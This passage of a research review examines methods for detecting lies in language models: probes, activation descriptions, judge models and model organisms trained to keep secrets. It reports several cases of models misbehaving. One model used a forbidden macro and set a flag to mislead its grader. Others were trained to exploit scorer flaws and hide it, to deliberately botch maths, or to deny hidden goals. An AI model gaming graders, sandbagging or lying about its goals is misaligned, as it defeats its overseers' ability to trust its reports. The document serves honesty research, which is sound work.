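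### Turning an activation into words

Labelled features limit researchers to a fixed dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained a model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. The work comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The method starts with two copies of the model under study. The researchers insert an activation h into the first copy's prompt, in place of one token's vector, and this copy writes a short description z. The second copy, which keeps only the layers up to the one where h came from, reads the description and tries to reconstruct the activation, giving ĥ. Training rewards descriptions that make the error ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The quality of reconstruction is

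fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A value of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be attending to in a piece of text, which they acknowledge introduces unknown biases. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

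One of the paper's examples comes close to testing for a signal at a particular word. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions at the token where the model gave its answer referred to deception and to something being incorrect, but those at earlier tokens did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as the model registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive.

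That timing fits a signal at the word better than a lasting deceptive state. But this is one transcript, and it is debatable whether it contains a lie. The sum is 491, as the model says, but the user is misled into thinking the tool produced this answer. The researchers checked their interpretation by tracing which features influenced the output. This confirmed that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied more on that answer than on the tool's result, but it did not test the references to deception.

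Another example is closer to a lie. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and put a variable, "No_macro_used=True", at the top of its script. The descriptions presented the variable as a trick to mislead the grader, although the model mentioned no such trick in anything it wrote. If the descriptions are accurate, the model represented both a false statement and a reason for making it.

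These descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model has read, and further training didn't reduce the rate. For example, a description might cite a historical source that the text never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers give repeated claims more weight. This rule is sensible in general, but it discounts a lie signal at a single word, which by definition wouldn't recur. It therefore treats the reference to deception at "491" as less reliable.

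Editing a description tests causation. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at the end of the first line. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description had no effect on this model.

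In a similar test, the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steering with the difference made the model choose odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. Because the edit didn't name the numbers it was meant to produce, this is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. The result supports the descriptions of what the model expects to earn a reward, but not the claim that Mythos Preview wanted to mislead a grader.

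The most systematic check was on whether models suspect they are being tested. Descriptions mentioned this suspicion more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made several of the prompts more realistic. Steering the model towards or away from the suspicion also changed the descriptions in the expected direction. The paper reports no comparable test for lies.

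The researchers' method for measuring this suspicion would also be poor at finding a lie at one word. They described 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing suspicion if any description mentioned a test. If a 1,000-token response had a lie signal at only three tokens, 50 random tokens would miss all three about 86% of the time. Describing every token is slow because each description is about 500 tokens long.

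Some hidden motives may be easier to find. The researchers examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. Descriptions often identified this motive, most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn, before the model had written anything. The motive appeared in the descriptions only when the researchers used a layer just before the middle of the network. At a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned some of the flaws but not the motive that connected them.

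## Lies that cannot be recognised from the text

Suppose researchers fine-tune two copies of the sales agent, one on service records in which the car's gearbox keeps failing and the other on records in which it never fails. A buyer asks both the same question, and both answer, "The gearbox is fine." The first copy is lying, if training made it believe the gearbox is faulty, and the second is honest. Because the two conversations are identical, a detector that reads only the text must give them the same score, so its AUROC on such pairs is exactly 0.5.

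A probe could do better than a reader of the text, because the two copies have different weights and so compute different activations for the same words. But any two fine-tuned models differ somehow, so a probe trained to tell these two apart would succeed even if neither represented anything about honesty. A more informative test is to train a probe on other lies and check whether it scores the lying copy higher. If it does, this lie has something in common with the lies in the training set that can't be in the words, since both copies produce the same ones.

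### Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito, Maiya and Marks, 2025) is a dataset that includes some lies of this kind. Open-weight models wrote all the lies. The dataset sorts them by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about (the "object of belief"). *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on four of the sets in Liars' Bench.

| Set | Object of belief | Reason for lying | What counts as a lie |
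|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | The model itself, such as whether it is human | The prompt tells it to convince the user | A claim that contradicts its established belief |
| Gender Secret | The user's gender, which it learned in training | Training taught it to keep the secret | Denying that it knows the gender |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | Facts about biosecurity and cybersecurity | The question comes with a harmful purpose | Choosing an answer that contradicts its belief |
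| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | What the model itself knows | The question concerns a hazardous task | Denying knowledge that it has |

To establish what the models believed, Kretschmar and colleagues questioned them several times without pressure and looked for consistent answers. For the gender secret, they checked that the model's other replies reflected the right gender.

A reader who knows that the speaker is an AI can recognise its claim to be human as false. But the same reader couldn't tell whether "I don't have any information about your gender" is a lie, because an honest model without that information would say the same thing. Existing detectors often had near-chance balanced accuracy on Liars' Bench, and they performed worst when the transcript alone couldn't reveal the lie.

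Faulty labels may explain part of this. Cooney and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, had another model check the Harm-Pressure Choice answers from Llama 3.3 70B. It disagreed with the answer key in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The researchers are unsure how much this affects the results, since a model can also believe a wrong answer. Training also only partly instilled the gender secret. A Liars' Bench model trained to believe the user was male assumed so only 49% of the time in new situations where the user's gender mattered.

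### Probes that reverse on new lies

Moustafa and colleagues tested whether better training data, deeper layers or more complex probes would help. They added 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, to training data like that of Liars' Bench. For the main comparison, they used only the fabrications. The table gives AUROCs for probes two-thirds of the way through Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The follow-up probes read the last token after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the prewritten answer "No".

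| Logistic probe | Convincing Game | Gender Secret | Harm-Pressure Choice | Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained elsewhere, averages over the response | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Trained elsewhere, reads the follow-up | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Trained on half of the same set, reads the follow-up | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Probes trained within each set averaged 0.93 over the two depths tested. The follow-up probe trained elsewhere read the same token and averaged 0.41, so the training data made a large difference. The probe that scored 0.84 and 0.13 is not directly comparable with these because it read different tokens.

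If every lie had a strong common signal and the probe had found it, all its scores would be well above 0.5. From the score of 0.13, Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a denial of hazardous knowledge as the inverse of a direct fabrication. That seems too strong, because a probe can rank lies below honest answers even if it has found a lie signal with the right sign. Suppose the lies in training tend to be more specific than the honest answers, and the probe learns to add 2 for a specific answer and 1 for a lie. It then gives 1 to a model that falsely says "I don't know how to do that" and 2 to a model that honestly explains.

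Kretschmar and colleagues had found an AUROC of 0.12 for Llama 3.3 70B on the same set, so the reversal isn't limited to Mistral or to DolusChat.

The high scores within each set don't establish a lie signal either. Every lie in the Knowledge Report set is a denial, so if most of the honest answers admit the knowledge, a probe could do well there just by recognising denials. The pattern rules out a common signal strong enough for a probe to find from any reasonable training set, but other differences between the sets could still be obscuring a weaker one.

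More varied training data didn't help. At the deeper layer, probes trained on fabrications did best on the Convincing Game, and those trained on omissions did best on both harm-pressure sets. The mixture of all three kinds wasn't the best on any set. However, the sample was small, and variety may need more examples before it helps.

Sparse autoencoder features did no better than raw activations at detecting deception in Gemma-2-27B, though Moustafa and colleagues had also expected them to isolate it more cleanly. A logistic probe scored 0.67, 0.51, 0.48 and 0.35 on the four sets with raw activations, and 0.67, 0.46, 0.48 and 0.31 with features from a public autoencoder with 131,072 features. Probes trained within each set did about equally well with either input.

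This is not surprising, because an autoencoder can't add information that the activations lack. It might make a signal easier to find if the signal were mixed with others. But these probes failed mainly because they learned the wrong difference from their training examples, which can also happen with sparse features.

The comparison may also be a poor test of whether models mark their own lies. According to Cooney and colleagues, Liars' Bench made its secret-keeping models by training Gemma 3 and models from three other families, not Gemma 2. Gemma-2-27B may therefore have only processed lies that other models wrote, without being trained to keep the gender secret itself.

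### Thirteen models with a verified secret

Cooney and colleagues suspected that many models trained to lie in such tests don't actually lie, because they either believe what they say or repeat it by reflex. They surveyed seven families of model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a chosen trait, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to hide.

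Many of these organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, whose answers about itself seem unreliable. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version about four traits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations. Between 17.5% and 20% of its answers contained a confession, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

They therefore trained 13 organisms on those two Qwen models, each with 27 billion parameters. The organisms had seven secrets between them:

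- assuming that the user is a woman
- assuming that the user is a man
- doing maths badly on purpose when the question is in English
- inventing citations on AI safety
- praising the work of Anthropic's researchers uncritically
- promoting itself over other models
- steering users away from harming animals

To train each organism, Cooney and colleagues wrote a prompt describing the secret and collected the model's responses to it. Another model made small corrections, and the researchers then fine-tuned on the corrected responses with the prompt removed. The resulting organism mentions the secret in its private reasoning but denies it to the user. In one example, it writes in its reasoning that the user is female, then tells the user that it has no information about their gender. The researchers discarded any lie if the reasoning showed no sign of the belief that the lie contradicted.

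The organisms might have learned to write this reasoning without believing it, because it was in their training data. So the researchers also tested the gender and maths organisms on tasks that involved the secret only indirectly. One task was to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms acted on their belief in 60% of such tasks with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths problems, including one disguised as a job interview puzzle. This is better evidence than in most earlier work. It shows that the belief affects related tasks, but doesn't show that the belief is active whenever the model denies it.

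Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in this test. To show that a model believes something it denies, researchers must first catch the lie, so the test leaves out any lie that no current method can expose.

They also tested instructed lies on 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. The models answered trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, and the researchers kept only questions that the model got right under a neutral prompt. The four detectors were:

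- a judge model that reads the reasoning and the answer
- the probe that averages over the response
- the probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?"
- a classifier that uses the model's yes-or-no probabilities on 50 unrelated questions

All four worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

On the trained lies, every detector except the judge did much worse. The unrelated-questions classifier fell furthest, from an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.62. Cooney and colleagues retrained the detectors for each organism, so outdated activations can't explain the drop. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.82, partly because the researchers kept only lies that the reasoning revealed.

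To test whether fine-tuning had caused the probes' poor results, Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret in an ordinary Qwen model's prompt. The averaging probe still did badly, with an AUROC of 0.68, so it apparently can't detect this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.90 to 0.93, and they conclude that fine-tuning caused its lower score on the fine-tuned model. But the prompt states the secret and tells the model to deny it. The probe may have relied on traces of that text, which the fine-tuned model's context lacks, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that fine-tuning damaged a lie signal.

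### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, tested seven of these organisms and reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They trained their probes on their FIBS transcripts, in which the context nearly always shows which statements are false. They also built an eighth organism that steers questions about graphics processors towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and denies doing so, when the prompt labels the user as an enterprise customer. It behaves normally when the label is "free".

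For their main result, Hollinsworth and colleagues compare two model organisms that both deny wanting to promote Bird Labs, though only one is lying. With the reasoning removed, a probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 99.5%, flagging 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. The researchers call the transcripts "structurally identical", but the wording may still differ. The denials also come from models with different weights, so a general difference between the models' probe scores could contribute to the result.

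The two customer labels provide a better control, because the model and the question stay the same and neither label reveals the secret. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers, the probe caught 94% of the denials to enterprise customers. It flagged only 2% of the denials to free customers, which are honest if the model has no such goal in that context. The probe is therefore probably detecting something the model computes about its own goal.

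The probe may be detecting only that the Bird Labs goal is active, rather than a representation of lying. But it was not trained on this goal, so something would still have to explain why it scores the goal as false. The probe also tended to score denials to free customers above honest answers to other questions, with an AUROC of 0.745. Merely asking about Bird Labs may raise the score, or the goal may still affect the activations slightly when the label switches it off.

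The other organisms were harder. In the table, lies are denials of the organism's own secret, and honest answers are denials of goals it doesn't have. The researchers remove the reasoning and add the question "Did you respond truthfully?". Self-report measures, without a probe, how much more likely the organism is to reply "No" than "Yes".

| Secret | Linear probe, one token | Axial probe, many tokens | Self-report |
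|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Praise for Anthropic's researchers | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Invented citations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Deliberately bad maths | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| User is a woman | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| User is a man | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Bird Labs is the easiest case for every method, so the 99.5% isn't typical. Self-report does about as well as the probes overall and much better on the two gender secrets, so the model's output also carried information about whether it had lied. The organism leaned further towards admitting to lying after a lie than after an honest denial, even if it would usually still have answered "Yes".

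Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the maths organism may not believe it has a secret when asked about it. A second method of reading activations also did worst on this organism. When the researchers first had it answer a maths question, the axial probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. But a deliberately wrong answer in the conversation is evidence that a text-only reader could also use. The researchers had also kept only lies in which the organism's reasoning mentioned the secret just before denying it. If such reasoning doesn't show that this organism believes it has a secret, it is also weaker evidence of belief in the other six.

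### One token or many

One probe can differ from another in how much of the activations it reads, which Hollinsworth and colleagues call its span, and in its capacity to learn complicated patterns. They compared four designs, all using the same six layers. The sizes in the table are for the 27-billion-parameter organisms.

| Probe | Tokens read | How it combines layers | Trainable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
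| Linear | One | Averages six separate predictions | 31,000 |
| Small neural network | One | Averages six separate predictions | 7.9 million |
| Covariance | All in the last exchange | Jointly, using averages and covariances | 4.0 million |
| Axial | All in the last exchange | Jointly, with attention across tokens and layers | 7.6 million |

Neither capacity nor span made much difference on the eight organisms. The small neural network, which has more capacity than the linear probe, had a median AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.90 for the linear probe. The covariance and axial probes reached 0.90 and 0.91.

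The number of tokens a probe reads may matter in another test, where a hint pushes a model away from the multiple-choice answer it gives without one. The covariance and axial probes consistently did better than both one-token designs. On a model of this size, the covariance probe has only about half as many trainable parameters as the small neural network, so parameter count alone can't explain its advantage. But it also combines the layers jointly instead of averaging separate predictions, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this from the effect of reading more tokens.

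Adding a follow-up question also makes it harder to learn where a lie is marked, because the last exchange then consists of that question and its ready-made answer. The long-span probes therefore read several tokens of the follow-up and none of the original lie, so their advantage on the hinted questions does not show that deception is a property of the whole response. The near-tie on the organisms does not rule this out either, because attention can carry information about the lie forward even to a single token of the follow-up.

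### Why the two groups disagree

Hollinsworth and colleagues compare their axial probe's median AUROC of 0.94 on the seven shared organisms with the 0.75 of Cooney and colleagues' "did you lie?" probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the axial probe without a follow-up question and kept the organism's reasoning in the context. That reasoning often states the secret, so the probe's input often included text that gives the lie away. In the same setting, linear probes on single layers reached between 0.74 and 0.86 at the four deeper layers. Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute about half of the gap between 0.75 and 0.94 to probe design if the axial probe is compared with the best of these layers, and all of it if compared with the worst.

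The figures without reasoning allow a cleaner comparison. Across the seven shared organisms, the per-organism results above give a median of 0.90 for the axial probe and 0.89 for the linear probe. Like the Institute's probe, this linear probe reads one token after a follow-up question. So neither the number of tokens read nor the use of a follow-up question can be the main reason for the difference between 0.89 and 0.75.

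Several differences between the two studies remain. Cooney and colleagues trained on lies about which country a city is in and scored the organism's own yes-or-no answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on FIBS, which covers 28 families of examples, and subtract the score after "No." from the score after "Yes.". The linear probe also averages over six layers. The Institute's figure includes organisms built on the older Qwen model, and the two groups used different honest answers for comparison. Training data and the subtraction seem the most likely causes, but no experiment has changed them one at a time. The FIBS probes also aren't better on every secret. On deliberately bad maths, the Institute's probe scored about 0.74 and the axial probe 0.70 with reasoning kept.

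Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Cooney and colleagues emphasise balanced accuracy at a strict cut-off, and Hollinsworth and colleagues emphasise AUROC. At a 2% rate of false alarms, the axial probe caught a median of 37% of the lies from the seven shared organisms. That corresponds to a balanced accuracy of

(0.37 + 0.98) / 2 ≈ 0.68

The Institute's probe scored 0.65. The comparison is rough because the two groups chose their cut-offs differently, but by this measure neither probe is nearly accurate enough to establish whether a particular denial is a lie. Results at a strict cut-off are also easy to get wrong. When Cooney and colleagues reimplemented the averaging probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, they found what appeared to be an error in how the published code set its cut-off. Correcting it lowered the share of role-play lies caught from 96% to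 73.2%.

The two groups' results are therefore more alike than their conclusions suggest. Both find that probes rank many trained lies above honest denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results are better evidence that lies have something in common, because their probes were trained on transcripts unrelated to these secrets.

### What such tests still miss

In July 2026, 19 teams competed in Aletheia's Quest, a contest to build lie detectors for three families of models. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, led for most of the month and published a retrospective in August. Its text-only entry had a mean AUROC of 0.926 on the two validation sets, and its entry that could also use the model's internals had 0.945. EleutherAI had expected internals to matter more.

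One reason for the small gap is that a text-only judge can use its own knowledge as well as the text. EleutherAI collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired each with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." Three judge models still separated false denials from true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. They seem to have used their own ability to answer a question as a guide to whether Gemma could. For one judge, that ability predicted whether the denial was false with an AUROC of about 0.82.

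A lie may therefore be recognisable from the text even when an honest reply to a different question is identical. This weakens some of Hollinsworth and colleagues' other evidence. On politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely, their probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model. But a judge model supplied the labels by reading the answers, so the text was enough to identify the falsehoods. In the hinted multiple-choice test, a judge with knowledge of the subject could also identify many of the wrong answers. Secrets about the model itself are a better test, because a judge can't use its knowledge of the world to check them. When EleutherAI tested denials of such secrets, judges did no better than chance.

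Probes were also inconsistent in the contest. The organisers' version of the "did you lie?" probe had AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.85, depending on the model and dataset. EleutherAI later tested five of its linear probes on 28 datasets, and each did very well on some but significantly worse than chance on at least one. EleutherAI's final entry used a probe only when a transcript involved tools and the judge had found no claim it could check.

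EleutherAI also criticises the contest's definition of a lie, which follows Liars' Bench. Under this definition, a false statement can be a lie even if the model announces that it is about to give a deceptive answer. In one Liars' Bench example, the model first says correctly that Ankara is in Turkey, then places it in Luxembourg "for the purpose of this exercise". A probe that gave this response a low score would be marked wrong, although the response would mislead hardly anyone.

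Deception without false statements is a larger gap. While using AI agents for its own research, EleutherAI noticed that an agent could mislead through its judgement calls and the way it weighs evidence. The sales agent could do this in an inspection summary by giving the new tyres a paragraph and mentioning only "some gear wear" at the end. If the gear is worn as well as cracked, every statement in the summary is true, so a detector of false claims would miss the deception.

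## Experiments that would tell the views apart

Most experiments so far changed several things at once. A prompt that made a model lie also put different words in its context, and models with different beliefs also had different weights. The six designs below are meant to vary one thing at a time. Two, the tests with altered labels and resampling at every token, use published methods. The other four are proposals based on the evidence, and one uses a published patching procedure.

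### Same words, opposite beliefs

The first proposal extends the comparison of the two fine-tuned sales agents. Copy A believes the gearbox is faulty, and copy B believes it is sound. Researchers verify both beliefs with indirect tasks, such as estimating a repair budget. Each copy then answers under two prompts. Under the first, the agent earns money by selling this car, and both copies answer, "Thanks for asking. The gearbox is fine." Under the second, it earns money by steering buyers towards a different car, and both answer, "Thanks for asking. The gearbox is faulty." A therefore lies only under the first prompt, and B only under the second.

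A single probe, trained on other lies, scores every token. If A_t(sell) is copy A's score at token t under the selling prompt, and so on, the quantity to plot is

D_t = [A_t(sell) − B_t(sell)] − [A_t(steer) − B_t(steer)]

Suppose A's different weights add 0.5 to all its scores, the selling prompt adds 0.3 to both copies' scores, and a lie adds 1. Under the selling prompt, A lies and scores 1.8 at the last word, while B scores 0.3. Under the other prompt, A scores 0.5, while B lies and scores 1.0. Comparing the copies under the selling prompt alone gives a difference of 1.5, which overstates the effect of lying. D_t is 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2, twice the effect of one lie, because the effects of the weights and the prompt cancel. The matched personas in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* don't allow this cancellation.

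If models mark a lie at the word that states it, D_t should be near 0 until "fine" or "faulty" and then rise. If they are in a lasting deceptive state, D_t would be high from "Thanks" onward. If there is a commitment point, D_t might rise somewhere between those words, provided the activations contain a prediction of the lie. If deception is a whole-response property, D_t should stay near 0 at every token, although a probe that reads all the tokens jointly could still separate lies from honest answers.

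Experimenters can separate a lie signal from a falsehood signal by having the buyer make the claim first, as in "My brother says the gearbox is fine" (or "faulty" under the second prompt). A falsehood signal would raise D_t at the brother's claim too, but a lie signal would not.

The main confound is belief. Smith and colleagues argue that establishing what a fine-tuned model believes, and why it acts as it does, is about as hard as it is for an ordinary model. Temptation is another confound, because under the selling prompt A has information and a reason to hide it, and a probe could detect this even if A went on to tell the truth. To test for this, researchers could add a rule to the prompt requiring agents to disclose faults. If the rule made both copies honest but D_t stayed high at "Thanks for asking", the probe would be detecting temptation rather than deception.

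### One lie in a long honest answer

In the second proposal, the buyer sends a list of ten questions, and only the answer about the gearbox affects the agent's commission. The researchers shuffle the questions, let the model write all the answers itself, and keep the responses that contain exactly one verified lie. They then plot the average probe score against the distance in tokens from the lie.

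The same list includes two controls: a question the model reliably gets wrong, to produce an honest mistake, and a question about what the last owner claimed, so that the model quotes a falsehood and corrects it. A lie signal should peak only at the lie, wherever it falls in the list, while a falsehood signal should also peak at the quotation. If the model is instead in a lasting state, scores should be high from the first answer, and moving the lie from the second answer to the ninth shouldn't change them. This prediction assumes the state lasts for most of the response. If the model entered it only on reaching the gearbox question, the result would be hard to tell from a signal tied to the words of the lie.

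If the model commits to the lie before stating it, the averaged curve might start to rise earlier. However, averaging can make a sudden jump look gradual. Suppose the score jumps from 0 to 1 at a single token in every response, and that token falls anywhere from 1 to 20 tokens before the lie. The averaged curve will climb steadily over those 20 tokens. Plotting individual responses as well would show whether the score rises gradually or jumps. If the signal is a property of the whole response, the curve should be flat for every single-token probe.

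The main confound is the topic, since a score might rise at "gearbox" only because the gearbox is the sensitive subject. Running the same list for a car with a working gearbox, which the agent can honestly call fine, would show how much of the peak comes from the topic.

Writing the lie into a finished honest answer would be much easier, but the model would then be reading a sentence it might never have written. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) faced a similar problem when it edited models' reasoning, and used a neutral sentence to measure the effect of the editing itself. A true but equally unexpected sentence in the same place would work as the control here.

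### Shifted and arbitrary labels

Moving every label in the word-by-word probe of April 2025 by one token would test whether a probe can learn to mark an arbitrary word. Its developer suggested this test but did not run it. A fuller version would train a series of probes, each with the label at a different position, from five tokens before the false word to five tokens after it.

Both word-level hypotheses predict that the probe with no shift will perform best. Performance should fall gradually at later tokens, which can receive information about the lie through attention, and sharply at earlier ones. If deception is a lasting state, all the tokens of a deceptive response carry the same pattern, so no probe in the series should distinguish the labelled token from its neighbours. If there is a commitment point, a probe at some earlier shift could work, provided the point tends to come at a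 similar distance from the lie. If deception is a property of the whole response, probes should fail at every shift.

The choice of honest examples can determine the result in advance. If a lie and its honest counterpart share the same context and opening words, probes with labels shifted back to those shared tokens must fail, because the activations there are identical. Shifting the labels to earlier tokens is informative only if the lie and the honest answer have different contexts, such as one inspection report that lists the fault and one that doesn't.

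Arbitrary labels test the probe rather than the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For comparison, they drew one of the 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary. "Dog" might become an adverb, and it then kept that label in every sentence. The random labels follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and define

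selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large network can memorise nearly any labelling, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also reversed the ranking of the layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Researchers looking for the layer that marks lies could make the same mistake by choosing a layer where individual words are easy to recognise.

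A selective probe could still be detecting sales talk, and low selectivity, as Barez and colleagues note, only leaves open what the probe has learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a stronger objection. Its probe reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that random labels can't be in the activations. Activations do identify words, and a probe that can identify a word has the information to learn that word's arbitrary label.

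For lies, the control should assign labels by statement instead of by word, since "fine" is a lie in some answers and honest in others. Researchers could randomly choose half of the true statements in their data, such as "the car comes with two sets of keys", and label the word that completes each one as a lie. If a probe learned these labels and still gave the same statements the same labels in new conversations, it would be able to memorise statements. Good results on lies that appear in both the training and test data would then be weak evidence that the probe detects lying.

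### One token or many

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes that read one token with probes that read many, but the probes also combined layers differently. A cleaner experiment would use the same attention probe throughout and change only the number of tokens it can read (1, 5, 20 or all of them), which keeps the number of trainable values the same. The researchers should also adjust the training until every version does equally well on random labels, because a probe with more input may still memorise more easily.

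Under either word-level hypothesis, a probe that reads only the token completing the claim should do about as well as one that reads the whole response, though a falsehood signal alone wouldn't distinguish a lie from a quoted falsehood. If lying is a lasting state, a probe should work reasonably well on any token, and reading more tokens should help by averaging out noise. If the model commits to lying partway through, probes should work better on tokens after that point than on tokens before it. Only the hypothesis that lying is a property of the whole response predicts that probes will fail on every single token but succeed on many tokens together.

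Better probe performance with many tokens would not be enough to distinguish these explanations, because combining weak evidence from each token would also improve performance. Mixing tokens between responses could distinguish them. Researchers would build an artificial deceptive response by taking the first activation from one deceptive response, the second from another, and so on. They would build artificial honest responses the same way, then train and test the probe on these mixtures.

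If each token carries some evidence on its own, the probe should do as well as before or better, because the mixed tokens no longer all share the noise of a single response. If the evidence lies only in how tokens relate to each other, mixing destroys it. In the earlier example, two values always differ in deceptive responses. Values taken from two separate deceptive responses would differ only half the time, as in the honest mixtures, so the probe would do no better than chance.

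### Patching before, at and after the lie

A published experiment on reasoning shows how to test token positions one at a time. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had language models solve problems step by step and saved the activation at every token the models wrote. They then asked the same question again, told the model to answer immediately, and replaced the activation at the last token of that prompt with one of the saved ones. If the model now gave the right answer, they labelled the saved activation "recovering". On average, 17% of activations were recovering in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Linear probes predicted the label with average AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.80, respectively.

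The labels are based on each activation's effect, so nobody has to decide in advance which word matters. But some activations may recover the answer only because the model was about to write it. A similar test on lies would have to distinguish activations that carry the content of a lie from those that mark it as a lie.

The proposal for lies therefore uses two sources of activations. To test the tokens before "fine", researchers copy activations from a run with the same report of a fault but no commission, in which the agent admits the fault. They then see whether the lying agent still writes "fine". Patching at "fine" can't change that word, which is already in the text, so the researchers measure what the agent says later. They copy activations from a run in which the report finds no fault in the gearbox and the agent says "fine" honestly. They let the lying agent continue, then ask it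 whether its answer was honest and, separately, whether the gearbox has a fault. They repeat this test with the tokens after "fine".

If the model uses a lie signal at the word "fine", replacing the activation there should make the model less likely to admit that it lied, without changing what it says about the gearbox. If both answers change, the patch has probably altered a belief about the gearbox or a falsehood signal. If lying is a lasting state, replacing the activation at one word should do little, because the surrounding tokens still carry the state, while replacing the activations at every token before the lie could prevent it. If the model commits to lying at a decisive token, patches at or just after that token should change whether it lies, but patches after the lie should not. If lying is a property of the whole response, patching several positions together should have a larger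 effect than their separate effects would suggest.

The main confound is that a model can answer the later questions by rereading the report and its own reply, even if it marked nothing at the time. The patch would then have no effect even if a signal existed. Preventing the later answer from attending to the report would make the test more sensitive.

*The Point of No Return* reports the closest patching experiment on deception, which replaced activations across whole sentences and did not test what the model did next.

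### Resampling at every token

Sentence-level resampling can't show whether a jump comes from a meaningful word or an incidental one. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 token by token in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. At each token of a response, they considered up to ten words with a probability of at least 5% each and sampled 30 continuations after each word. They then fitted a statistical model to detect abrupt changes in the distribution of final answers.

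In one response, the right answer, the actress Robin Tunney, was the most likely final answer until the model wrote "Mia" in its first step of reasoning. After that, it nearly always answered Mia Sara. In another, the final answer to a sum depended on whether the model opened a bracket. The share of responses with at least one abrupt change ranged from 0% on questions about coin flips to 63% on a task that required joining the last letters of names.

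Applied to lies, resampling directly tests the commitment hypothesis, which predicts that p_t, the chance that the finished response deceives, jumps before the false word. If the context has already put the model in a deceptive state that reliably leads to lying, p_t should start high and stay there. The other three hypotheses are about activations, so they make no prediction about p_t, which resampling estimates from text alone.

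The difficulty is cost. With M continuations from each of two neighbouring prefixes, and a chance of deception near p in both, the standard error of the difference is

√(2p(1 − p) / M)

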